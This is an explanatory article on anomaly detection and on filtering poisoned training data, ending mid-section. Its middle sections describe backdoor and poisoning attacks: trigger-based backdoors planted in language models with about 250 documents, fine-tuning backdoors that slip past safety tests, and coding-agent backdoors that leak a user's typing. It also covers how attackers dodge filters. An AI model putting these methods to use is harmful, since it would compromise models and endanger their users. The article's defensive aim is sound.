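# Anomaly Detection as a Security Tool: Methods, and Their Use for Filtering Poisoned or Corrupted Training Data

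## What anomaly detection is and how security uses it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding items in a dataset that differ from what is normal there. Banks use it to spot stolen credit cards, and engineers use it to spot failing spacecraft components from unusual sensor readings. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), dates the study of the problem in statistics to the 19th century. Anomaly detection has two main uses in computer security. Security teams run detectors over live activity, such as logins or network traffic, to catch intrusions in progress. Developers of machine-learning models run them over training data, the examples from which a model learns, to remove examples that an attacker planted or that were corrupted.

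### Anomalies, scores and thresholds

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". To make this exact, the paper describes normal data by a probability density p⁺(x), which is high where normal points are common and low where they are scarce. A point x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) is at or below some small cutoff. The definition is useful only if most normal data fall within a fairly small region, but anomalies may lie anywhere outside it.

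Because p⁺ is almost never known in advance, a detector first fits a model of normal data to a set of examples. It then gives each point an anomaly score, which measures how far the point departs from that model. If the fitted density is p̂, a common score is s(x) = −log p̂(x), which grows as the point becomes less probable. The detector flags every point whose score exceeds a threshold.

The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2007, gives a simple example. Over a training period, a monitoring tool observes that web activity uses an average of 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours. That figure is the tool's model of normal use, or profile. Suppose the hourly figure has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (our number, not the guide's), and an hour's score is its distance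 from the average in standard deviations. An hour at 15% scores 1 and an hour at 21% scores 4, so with a threshold of 3 the tool alerts an administrator only about the second.

A score is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Chandola and colleagues point out that with scores, an analyst can rank the points and examine only the top few, or pick a threshold that suits the application.

Whether a point is anomalous can depend on its context. Spending $1,000 in a week in July is odd for a shopper whose weekly bill is usually $100, even if the same shopper spends $1,000 every Christmas week. A group of points can also be anomalous even when no single point in it is. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer log in which a buffer overflow (a memory error that attackers exploit to run their own code), a remote login and a file transfer occur together. Each event is unremarkable elsewhere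 in the log, but the combination is typical of a break-in followed by data theft. A detector that scores events one at a time can miss this combination, and it can miss poisoned training examples that look ordinary individually for the same reason.

An anomaly doesn't have to be bad, either. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a collection of cat photographs that includes a dog, which doesn't belong, and a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, which does. They note that both lie in regions of low probability and that the methods for finding them are essentially the same. A high score therefore shows that a point is unusual, but not whether it is malicious.

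### Clean and contaminated training data

An anomaly detector is itself trained on data, which may already contain bad points. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes two cases. In novelty detection, the detector learns from clean data and then judges new points. In outlier detection, the training data already contain bad points, and the detector tries to fit the region where the data are most concentrated while ignoring points outside it. Filtering a dataset collected from the internet is usually outlier detection, because the detector has to learn what is normal from the same data that need cleaning.

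Ruff and colleagues model contaminated training data as draws from the mixture (1 − ε)P⁺ + εP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal points, P⁻ is the distribution of bad points, and ε is the contamination rate, the share of the data that is bad. The larger ε is, the more the bad points distort the boundary the detector fits.

A small amount of contamination can do a lot of harm. In the bandwidth example, an intruder might already have been copying files out over the web during 5% of the training hours, pushing web activity to 33% in those hours. The average would rise only from 13% to 14%, but the standard deviation would rise from 2 points to about 4.8. An hour at 21% would then score about 1.5 instead of 4 and pass unnoticed. The intruder's own hours would score about 4, instead of 10 against a clean profile.

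The arrangement of the bad points matters as well as their number. According to scikit-learn, the available outlier detectors assume that outliers sit in sparse regions, so bad points that form a dense cluster may pass as normal. An attacker who plants many near-identical examples creates such a cluster. A detector trained on clean data avoids this problem as long as the cluster lies where clean data are scarce, which is a strong reason to want a verified clean set. However, Ruff and colleagues consider it rather rare in practice to have examples that are all known with confidence to be normal.

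### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 points, 100 of them bad, so ε is 1%. A detector flags some points, and someone then checks every point by hand.

| | Bad points | Good points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad points that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good points that it flags by mistake, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged points that are bad, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Precision is low because good points outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so flagging even 2% of the good points produces more false alarms than correct detections.

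All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce them. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad point scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. It does not depend on the contamination rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC and poor precision. The detector in the table could well have an AUROC above 0.9, even though about seven in ten of its flags are false.

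### Watching live events

Intrusion detection is the older of the two security uses. *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, published by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning in 1987, rests on the hypothesis that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so security violations will show up as unusual patterns in its records. Someone guessing passwords, for example, produces an unusual number of failed logins. Denning's design kept statistical profiles of users' normal behavior and compared new activity with them. The hypothesis is plausible, but a system based on it can raise false alarms when honest staff do something unusual, and it can miss a patient intruder who sticks to normal behavior.

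The main alternative to anomaly detection is signature matching, which searches for attacks that someone has already described. A signature is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat, such as an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe. For network traffic, MITRE's *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, describes software that captures packets, normalizes them, and compares each one with a database of signatures. Signature matching needs no model of normal behaviour and is very effective against known threats, but a small change to an attack can defeat it. In an example from NIST's guide, an attacker renames the attachment freepics2.exe to evade a rule that looks for freepics.exe.

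An anomaly detector doesn't need a list of known attacks. It may catch a new kind of malware because the infected computer suddenly starts sending large numbers of emails or opening many network connections. But it can also raise false alarms. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it is likely to set off an alert when it does. Analysts also often struggle to work out why an anomaly detector raised an alert, whereas a signature identifies the pattern that matched. Most intrusion detection products use more than one method.

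An intruder's activity can end up in the data from which a live detector learns what is normal. Models that developers train on outside data share this weakness.

### Filtering training data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model may have billions of them. In supervised learning, developers supply labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". The training procedure compares the model's output for an example with the label, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this across the dataset, often many times. The model learns to recognise spam from the examples rather than from a rule written by a developer, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence what it learns.

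Outsiders often control some of a model's training data. Gathering and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many organisations collect it from external sources that an attacker may have compromised, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning. One of their real examples is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users and instead learned offensive statements. In another, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

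Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate poisoning. In 2008, researchers designed an early attack of this kind against spam filters, in which the attacker sends spam containing long sequences of words that appear in legitimate email. A filter that trains on these messages starts to treat legitimate email as spam, and eventually its owner has to switch it off. These attacks are usually detectable because the model's measured performance drops.

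Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one input or a few. For example, an attacker might want a malware scanner to pass one particular file, without needing to change its verdict on any other. A routine accuracy test is unlikely to include that file, so the model may appear to work normally.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers that NIST lists as the first backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class. It can still classify ordinary images correctly, but it assigns images with the patch to the attacker's class. A backdoor attack requires more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone must alter the training data and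 later place the trigger in an input to the finished model.

An attacker can pursue these aims in different ways, two of which differ in how they treat labels. In label flipping, the attacker attaches wrong labels to examples. This takes little skill and no knowledge of the model, although degrading the model's overall performance this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. A person who compares an example with its label can in principle notice the mismatch.

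That check misses a clean-label poison because the label is correct. NIST regards this as a realistic threat wherever the attacker doesn't control labelling. For example, attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus software may assign the labels. The attacker therefore has to alter the content of the example. One technique, feature collision, makes small changes to a picture of a dog, for example, until a neural network's internal encoding of it nearly matches that of one particular picture of a fish. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a human inspector and is labelled "dog". A model trained on it may then classify that fish as a dog. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

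Data can also be corrupted by accident, as when annotators click the wrong box, sensors drift or fail, or clerks mistype a patient's weight. A single accidental error can be identical to a poisoned example, since a mislabeled photograph is the same data point whether or not the mistake was deliberate. Accidental errors can also be systematic, as when a badly worded instruction leads annotators to repeat one mistake thousands of times. But accidental errors aren't designed to evade a filter, and many of a broken thermometer's readings are far from any plausible temperature. An attacker can choose the examples that do the most damage and may be able to test different versions against a copy of the filter until one gets through, so a filter's success against accidental errors is weak evidence that it will work against poisoning.

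Filtering, also called data sanitization, removes suspect examples before the final training run. It relies on what NIST calls the insight that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones, much as Denning's design relied on intruders behaving abnormally. The difference must be in something the detector measures. Detectors that learn from unlabelled data also need normal points to be far more frequent than anomalies, which Chandola and colleagues identify as an implicit assumption. These assumptions are often reasonable for faulty sensors and careless labels, but an attacker has good reason to make them false, either by planting enough examples to shift what counts as normal or by making each one resemble the good data.

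## Deciding what the attacker can do and what the defender can trust

An attacker has to control a fair amount of the data to shift what a filter treats as normal. An attacker who instead disguises each poisoned example may need far fewer of them, but has to know more about the filter. Which attack a defender should worry about depends largely on where the data come from, so it makes sense to write down a threat model (what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want) before choosing a filter.

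### The attacker's access, knowledge and goal

Attackers differ in which part of an example they can control. Someone who emails a company can add messages to the training data for its spam filter, but may have no control over how the company labels them. The owner of a website can replace a picture that a dataset links to. A dishonest annotator can change labels but not pictures, so a detector that checks only the pictures will miss the changed labels. To catch them, it has to compare each picture with its label.

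Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the clean training data, the model, and the inputs the attacker wants the trained model to get wrong. The third matters because an attack built around one photograph is unlikely to work on others, even those of the same kind of object. An attacker who can't predict the exact input needs another method, such as a backdoor.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. This is often unrealistic, but Cinà and colleagues consider it a helpful worst case for evaluating defences. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a substitute model, design poisons against the substitute and use them on the target. These poisons often work on the target too, so keeping a model secret gives only limited protection.

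The defender should also consider what the attacker knows about the filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. Most filters appear in published research, so it is safer to assume that a capable attacker knows the method, if not the exact threshold.

The attacker's goal affects how many poisons there are to find. Changing a model's output on one input may take far fewer poisons than making it worse at everything. The attacker may also want a specific error, such as classifying a piece of malware as harmless, or just any error. Poisons meant to cause a specific error often share a label, which narrows the defender's search. Some attackers instead want to extract private information about a system's users or data.

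Filtering also depends on the defender controlling the training run. Cinà and colleagues describe a company with little computing power that hands its dataset to an outside firm to train the model. A dishonest firm can add whatever it likes after the company has filtered the data. Measuring the model's accuracy on the company's own test examples is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

Defenders also commonly download a pretrained model and train only its last part on new data. They can filter the new data, but many filters measure distances between representations, the lists of numbers with which a model encodes its inputs. If those representations come from the downloaded model, the filter's scores depend on a model an attacker may have supplied.

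### How much data an attacker can reach

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name can serve new pictures from the old addresses. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker who bought enough expired names could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is around 40,000. This attacker could replace the pictures, but not any captions that the dataset's publisher had stored with the addresses.

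Developers pretrain language models mostly on text from the public web. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to control 0.1%, which few could do.

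Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as models and their datasets grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

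The planted backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 other documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

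The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

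Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

These results have limits. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiments don't show how many web pages an attacker would have to publish for 250 to survive a developer's collection and cleaning. The largest model was also small by 2026 standards. Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more serious attack through pretraining data that leads to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on someone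 else's computer.

Even so, a defender should estimate the number of poisoned documents as well as their share of the dataset. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents of the gibberish kind. A filter that removes 150 of them leaves 100, which was too few in these experiments, so a recall of 60% would be enough. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to remove 2,400, which requires a recall of 96%. The required recall doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but a larger dataset makes the poisons harder to find.

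### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage after pretraining, in which developers train a model on selected examples to turn it into an assistant or adapt it to a task. The examples often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

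They did test what would happen if an attacker could poison the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful questions. Half of the harmful questions contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, while the rest had no trigger and were paired with refusals. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The models still refused harmful questions without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the backdoor.

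Poisoning can do more harm in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's machine. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that when developers obtain datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from others, poisoned ones can trigger remote code execution.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in two small open models. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file, the agent issued a command the attacker had chosen. To test how the amount of poison affected the attack, they used a command that leaks everything the user types into the terminal. When the number of poisoned examples was 10% of the number of clean ones or less, the attack never worked on unfamiliar code repositories. At 25% it worked in roughly a third to three-fifths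 of trials, and at 50% in more than four-fifths.

The clean set held about 2,400 examples, so some 240 poisoned ones were not enough for the backdoor to carry over to new settings. The figure of 250 therefore does not hold in every case, and a more complicated behaviour may need more poison. A contractor who supplies a few examples would struggle to reach 25%, but Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. This attacker can use as much poison as they like, and the victim never sees the data, so cannot filter it.

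### What the defender has to trust

A filter needs a reference point, and an attacker who can corrupt that reference point can mislead the filter. Han and colleagues sort filters by what the defender must already know.

Some filters rely on the labels of the whole training set. Deep k-NN, for example, finds the examples most similar to a given one and flags it if its label differs from the most common label among them. This suits clean-label poisons, such as a dog picture that an attacker has disguised by feature collision so that it sits among fish in the model's representation but is still labelled "dog". Han and colleagues see no advantage in the method when the attacker can change labels. That seems too strong for a few scattered false labels, which would also differ from their neighbours' labels. It is right if the attacker can relabel most of a neighbourhood, because the method would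 then flag the correctly labelled examples there.

Other filters use no trusted labels or examples and instead look for outliers or suspicious clusters in the data. These filters assume that poisons are statistically unusual, although Han and colleagues describe them as assuming nothing. They also tend to discard a lot of good data. *Meta-Sift*, by Zeng and colleagues, tested five criteria for selecting clean examples from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. According to Han and colleagues, none was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

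A trusted set, a small set of examples that someone has verified as clean, gives the filter a firmer reference point. Defences differ greatly in how large a set they need. Some need 100 examples and others 1,000, while a method called De-Pois uses 20% of the training data by default, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. When its developers reduced that share towards 0.5%, or 250 images, its accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) both fell from about 0.9 to 0.7.

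Han and colleagues argue for a fourth option, giving the defender a few verified examples of both clean and poisoned data. Their filter, SAGE, works this way. A filter based only on clean examples has to treat every departure from them as suspect. Verified poisons show which departures matter, but someone has to find them first, and poisons from one attack may be of little help in detecting the next.

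### When the trusted set contains poison

Manual inspection is the obvious way to build a trusted set, but it can miss most poisons that alter an image's features and leave its label correct. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional annotators to inspect images from 16 attacks. Han and colleagues report that the annotators missed over 86% of these poisons, which is close to chance.

The filters were very sensitive to such misses. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on a trusted set, and the performance of all five collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One of them performed worse than a random baseline with a single poisoned image among 100.

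Together, these results make inspection an unreliable way to get clean data. Suppose 1% of a dataset is clean-label poisons, and the defender draws 1,000 examples at random. About 10 will be poisoned. Inspectors who miss 86% of the poisons will leave eight or nine in the supposedly clean set, or just under 1% of it.

If poison is rarer, such as the 0.01% in Carlini's result, a random draw of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing none, even without inspection. But a defender who wants verified poisons would have to inspect 10,000 examples on average to come across one, and over 70,000 to recognise one if inspectors miss 86% of them. Verified poisons are more likely to come from a forensic investigation after an attack than from routine checks.

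A defender can avoid depending on inspectors by collecting the trusted set through a channel the attacker can't reach, for example by having staff take the photographs. But staff photographs may differ from web photographs in harmless ways, and the filter will then flag good web photographs as anomalies.

### Matching filters to threats

For each combination of threat and trusted resource, the table lists the kinds of filter whose assumptions can still hold. An adaptive attack may defeat any of these filters.

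| What the attacker does | Defender trusts the labels | Defender trusts nothing | Defender has a clean trusted set | Defender has verified examples of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches false labels | Comparison with neighbours' labels, if the false labels are few and scattered | Outlier and clustering filters, if the poisons stand out | Comparison with the trusted set, whose labels people can check | Comparison with both kinds |
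| Alters content and leaves labels correct | Comparison with neighbours' labels | Outlier and clustering filters, often with heavy loss of good data | Comparison with the trusted set, if it comes from a source the attacker can't reach | Comparison with both kinds, if an investigation has confirmed some poisons |
| Plants documents in unlabelled text | None, as there are no labels | Outlier filters, if the documents look unusual | Comparison with text from a known source | Comparison with both kinds, once someone has found some of the documents |
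| Supplies a finished model | None, as the defender never sees the data | None | None | None |

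## The main families of detectors and what each assumes

Outlier filters score points differently, so a point can look extreme under one score and ordinary under another. Suppose ten accounts make 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 50, 50 and 51 login attempts in a day, and an attacker controls the last three.

The simplest score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The mean is 22.4 and the standard deviation is 18.3, so the account with 51 attempts is 1.6 deviations from the mean, and a threshold of 3 would flag nothing. Without the attacker's accounts, the mean would be 10.4 and the standard deviation 0.9, which would put 51 about 45 deviations away. As in the bandwidth example, the bad points inflate the standard deviation and so make one another harder to detect. Statisticians call this masking.

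The median is much harder to shift than the mean. Here it is 11, and the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from the median) is 1, so 51 is 40 such deviations from the median. This method works as long as fewer than half of the points are bad, but extending it to data with many columns takes more complicated mathematics.

### Density models

A density model estimates how common each kind of point is and gives rare points high scores. The simplest version fits a Gaussian, or bell curve. For data with several features (the columns of a table), the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

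d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the list of feature means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. If two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on each feature, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more unusual because a high value of one feature normally comes with a high value of the other. Faster methods that score each feature separately and add up the results would treat the two points alike.

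The Gaussian model assumes that normal data form a single cloud shaped like an ellipse. It takes little compute because it needs only the means and the covariance matrix, but it misses anomalies that fall between clusters. In the login example, an account with 22 attempts would get the most normal score, even though no account in the data comes close to 22.

A Gaussian mixture model uses several bell curves, each with its own centre, shape and weight. This suits data with several normal states, such as a machine that idles, warms up and runs. Someone has to choose the number of curves, and the model can fit a curve to a cluster of bad points. With two curves, it would probably fit one to the attacker's accounts and treat 50 attempts as a second kind of normal behaviour.

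Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the overall shape. It places a small bump on every training point and adds up the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/nh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

K is the shape of the bump, h is its width, and n is the number of points. With bell-shaped bumps of width 1, the estimated density in the login example is 0.104 at 50 and 0.105 at 12, so the score barely separates the attacker's accounts from an honest one. Scoring a point requires comparing it with every training point, which is slow for large datasets. Ruff and colleagues note that the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features.

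Neural networks can model densities in higher dimensions, but they also miss some anomalies. Normalizing flows, for example, are networks that compute an exact density for each input, yet they often assign high densities to anomalous images. According to Ruff and colleagues, one suggested reason is that low-level features dominate the density estimate.

### Neighbour methods

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector scores a point by its distance to its kth closest neighbour, or by its average distance to the k closest. It assumes that normal points have close neighbours and anomalies don't.

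k determines how large a group of bad points can escape detection. With k = 1, each account with 50 attempts scores 0, because the other one is identical to it. The account with 51 scores 1, the same as the honest accounts with 9 and 12. With k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of each attacking account is the honest account with 12 attempts, so the attacking accounts score 38, 38 and 39, while no honest account scores above 2. But if the attacker added a fourth account with 50 attempts, all four would score 1. Raising k further catches larger groups, but also flags small legitimate ones, such as a company's three system administrators.

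The local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts for the fact that some normal groups are more spread out than others. Office computers may all send similar amounts of traffic, while servers vary widely. A hijacked office computer could then be closer to its neighbours than a healthy server is to other servers, and kNN would rank the server as more suspicious. LOF instead compares each point's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

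1. The reachability distance from x to a neighbour o is the larger of two numbers: the actual distance between them, and the distance from o to its own kth neighbour.
2. The local density of x is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbours.
3. LOF(x) is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of x.

A score near 1 means a point's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. All three of the attacker's accounts score exactly 1 with k = 2, but about 10 with k = 3, where the honest accounts stay below 1.5. LOF therefore shares kNN's weakness against tight groups.

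Both methods are slow on large datasets. A direct search of a million points compares about 500 billion pairs, although indexes and approximate searches can reduce this. The results also depend on the units used. Differences in salary in dollars will outweigh differences in age in years unless someone rescales the columns. When there are many features, distances tend to become similar, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest.

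### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, started from the observation that anomalies are "few and different", which makes them easy to separate from everything else. Their isolation forest builds many random trees. To build one, the algorithm picks a feature at random, picks a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and cuts the data in two there. It keeps cutting each part until every point is alone or the points left together are identical. The path length h(x) is the number of cuts it takes to isolate x. The anomaly score is:

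s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

E[h(x)] is the average path length over all the trees, and n is the number of points used to build each one. c(n) is the expected path length in a random tree of that size. It equals 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Dividing by c(n) makes scores comparable between trees of different sizes.

For trees built on 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2. A point that takes 10.2 cuts on average to isolate scores 2⁻¹, or 0.5. One that takes 2 cuts scores 0.87, and one that takes 15 scores 0.36.

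In the login example, c(10) is 3.86. If every tree uses all ten accounts, the account with 51 attempts takes 2.05 cuts on average to isolate and scores 0.69, the highest score. No cut can separate the two accounts with 50 attempts, so the algorithm adds a standard allowance of one cut to their path length. Their average path length is 3.08 and their score is 0.58, slightly below the score of the honest account with 9 attempts.

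The table shows how the detectors described so far score each account. Higher scores are more suspicious. LOF uses three neighbours, with ties going to the lower value.

| Login attempts | Standard deviations from mean | Median absolute deviations from median | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to third neighbour | LOF | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
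| 10 (three accounts) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 11 (two accounts) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.60 |
| 50 (two accounts) | 1.5 | 39 | 0 | 38 | 10.3 | 0.58 |
| 51 | 1.6 | 40 | 1 | 39 | 10.3 | 0.69 |

Building each tree on a small random sample reduces masking. If 1% of a large dataset is bad, a sample of 256 points contains only two or three bad points on average, often too few to mask one another. Sampling also limits computing time. The time to build the trees doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and the time to score the data grows only in proportion to the number of points.

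*On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that the method effectively finds geometrically isolated points in a finite sample. Isolation forest is weaker on points whose features are each ordinary but unusual in combination, because each cut uses only one feature.

### One-class methods

One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal data without estimating how dense the data are inside it. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the training points. It chooses a centre c and a radius R to minimise

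R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each ξᵢ measures how far point i lies outside the sphere. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, caps the share of training points outside the sphere, so choosing it means guessing how much of the data to exclude. A new point's score is ‖x − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the sphere.

A plain sphere is a crude boundary. In the login example, a sphere that includes all ten accounts runs from 9 to 51 and is centred on 30, where there are no accounts. SVDD therefore usually measures distances with a kernel, a function that compares pairs of points as if they were in a space with many more dimensions. A sphere in that space can correspond to a curved boundary, or several separate ones, in the original data. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) instead uses a flat surface to separate the data from the origin of that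 space. With the common Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent.

Kernel-based boundary methods assume that normal data fill a compact region whose shape the kernel can describe. If the boundary is too loose, they miss the anomalies inside it, including bad training points that pushed it outwards. Standard versions compare every pair of training points, so they become slow beyond some tens of thousands.

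Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network φ and trains it to map all the training data close to a fixed centre c, by minimising the average of ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖². It can handle large collections of images, but the network can reduce this average to zero by mapping every input to c, which leaves it unable to detect anomalies. Developers prevent this collapse by restricting the network's design, adding a second training objective or supplying some known anomalies.

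Training a deep one-class method also pulls any poisoned examples towards the centre. A comparison in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) accordingly lists clean training data as a requirement for these methods, but not for one-class SVMs, kNN, LOF or isolation forest.

### Reconstruction methods

Reconstruction methods compress each point, try to restore it, and score it by the squared difference between the original and the restored version. They assume that normal data follow patterns that allow good compression, and that anomalies break those patterns.

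Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the data vary most. If the rows of a matrix W hold those directions, and the data have mean zero, the anomaly score of a record x is ‖x − WᵀWx‖². Suppose a table records people's heights in both centimetres and inches. Normal records lie along a line, so PCA can replace the two numbers with one. A record of 180 cm and 60 inches lies off the line and gets a high score. But a record of 300 cm and 118 inches lies almost exactly on the line and gets a score near zero, although nobody is that tall.

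An autoencoder does the same job with a neural network that squeezes the input through a narrow middle layer. It can learn curved patterns that PCA can't, but a network must be trained for each dataset. It misses anomalies that are easy to restore. When Ruff and colleagues tested nine detectors on photographs of manufactured goods, the autoencoder reached an AUROC of 36.8% on carpet defects, which is worse than guessing, while a deep one-class method reached 90.6%. On wood, kernel density estimation did best, with 94.7%.

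An autoencoder trained on contaminated data can eventually learn to reconstruct the bad points too. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that tracks how closely each point resembles its reconstruction early in training, before this happens. The method then looks for sparse regions among the resulting patterns and removes the points there before fitting the final detector. It doesn't require the contamination rate, but it still assumes that bad points fall in sparse regions, now among these patterns. Bad points that all behave alike during training could form a dense group and be missed.

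### Scoring features from pretrained models

All of these scores depend on how the data represent each item. In raw pixels, a white cat may be closer to a white dog than to a black cat. A network pretrained on a large collection of images can turn each picture into a representation that reflects its content, and a simple detector can then measure distances between these representations. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, note that kNN on such representations outperformed more elaborate image detectors.

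Tables long lacked a comparable source of features, because one table's columns have little in common with another's. Bershtman and Cohen's detector, ZEN, applies kNN to representations from TabPFN, a network pretrained on many synthetic tables. ZEN also reduces the influence of suspicious training points without deleting them. It gives each training point j a trust weight wⱼ = exp(−λâⱼ), where âⱼ measures how far the point lies from its own neighbours and λ controls the strength of the correction. It then divides every distance to j by wⱼ, so a new point beside an isolated training point no longer looks normal.

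The pretrained features alone improved detection very little. On contaminated data, plain kNN had a mean AUROC of 74.1% using TabPFN's representations and 73.9% using the original columns. The complete ZEN method reached 79.7%, with most of the improvement coming from its additional steps, which include the trust weights and averaging over random subsets of the columns.

Scoring with pretrained features requires at least one pass through the network for each item, plus the neighbour search. The method will miss anomalies in details that the network discards. For example, a network trained to recognise objects may represent two photographs almost identically even if one has a faint watermark.

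### Language models as detectors

A language model has already learned some of what normal logs, sentences and records look like. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Ding, 2024) divides the detection methods that use this into prompting and contrasting.

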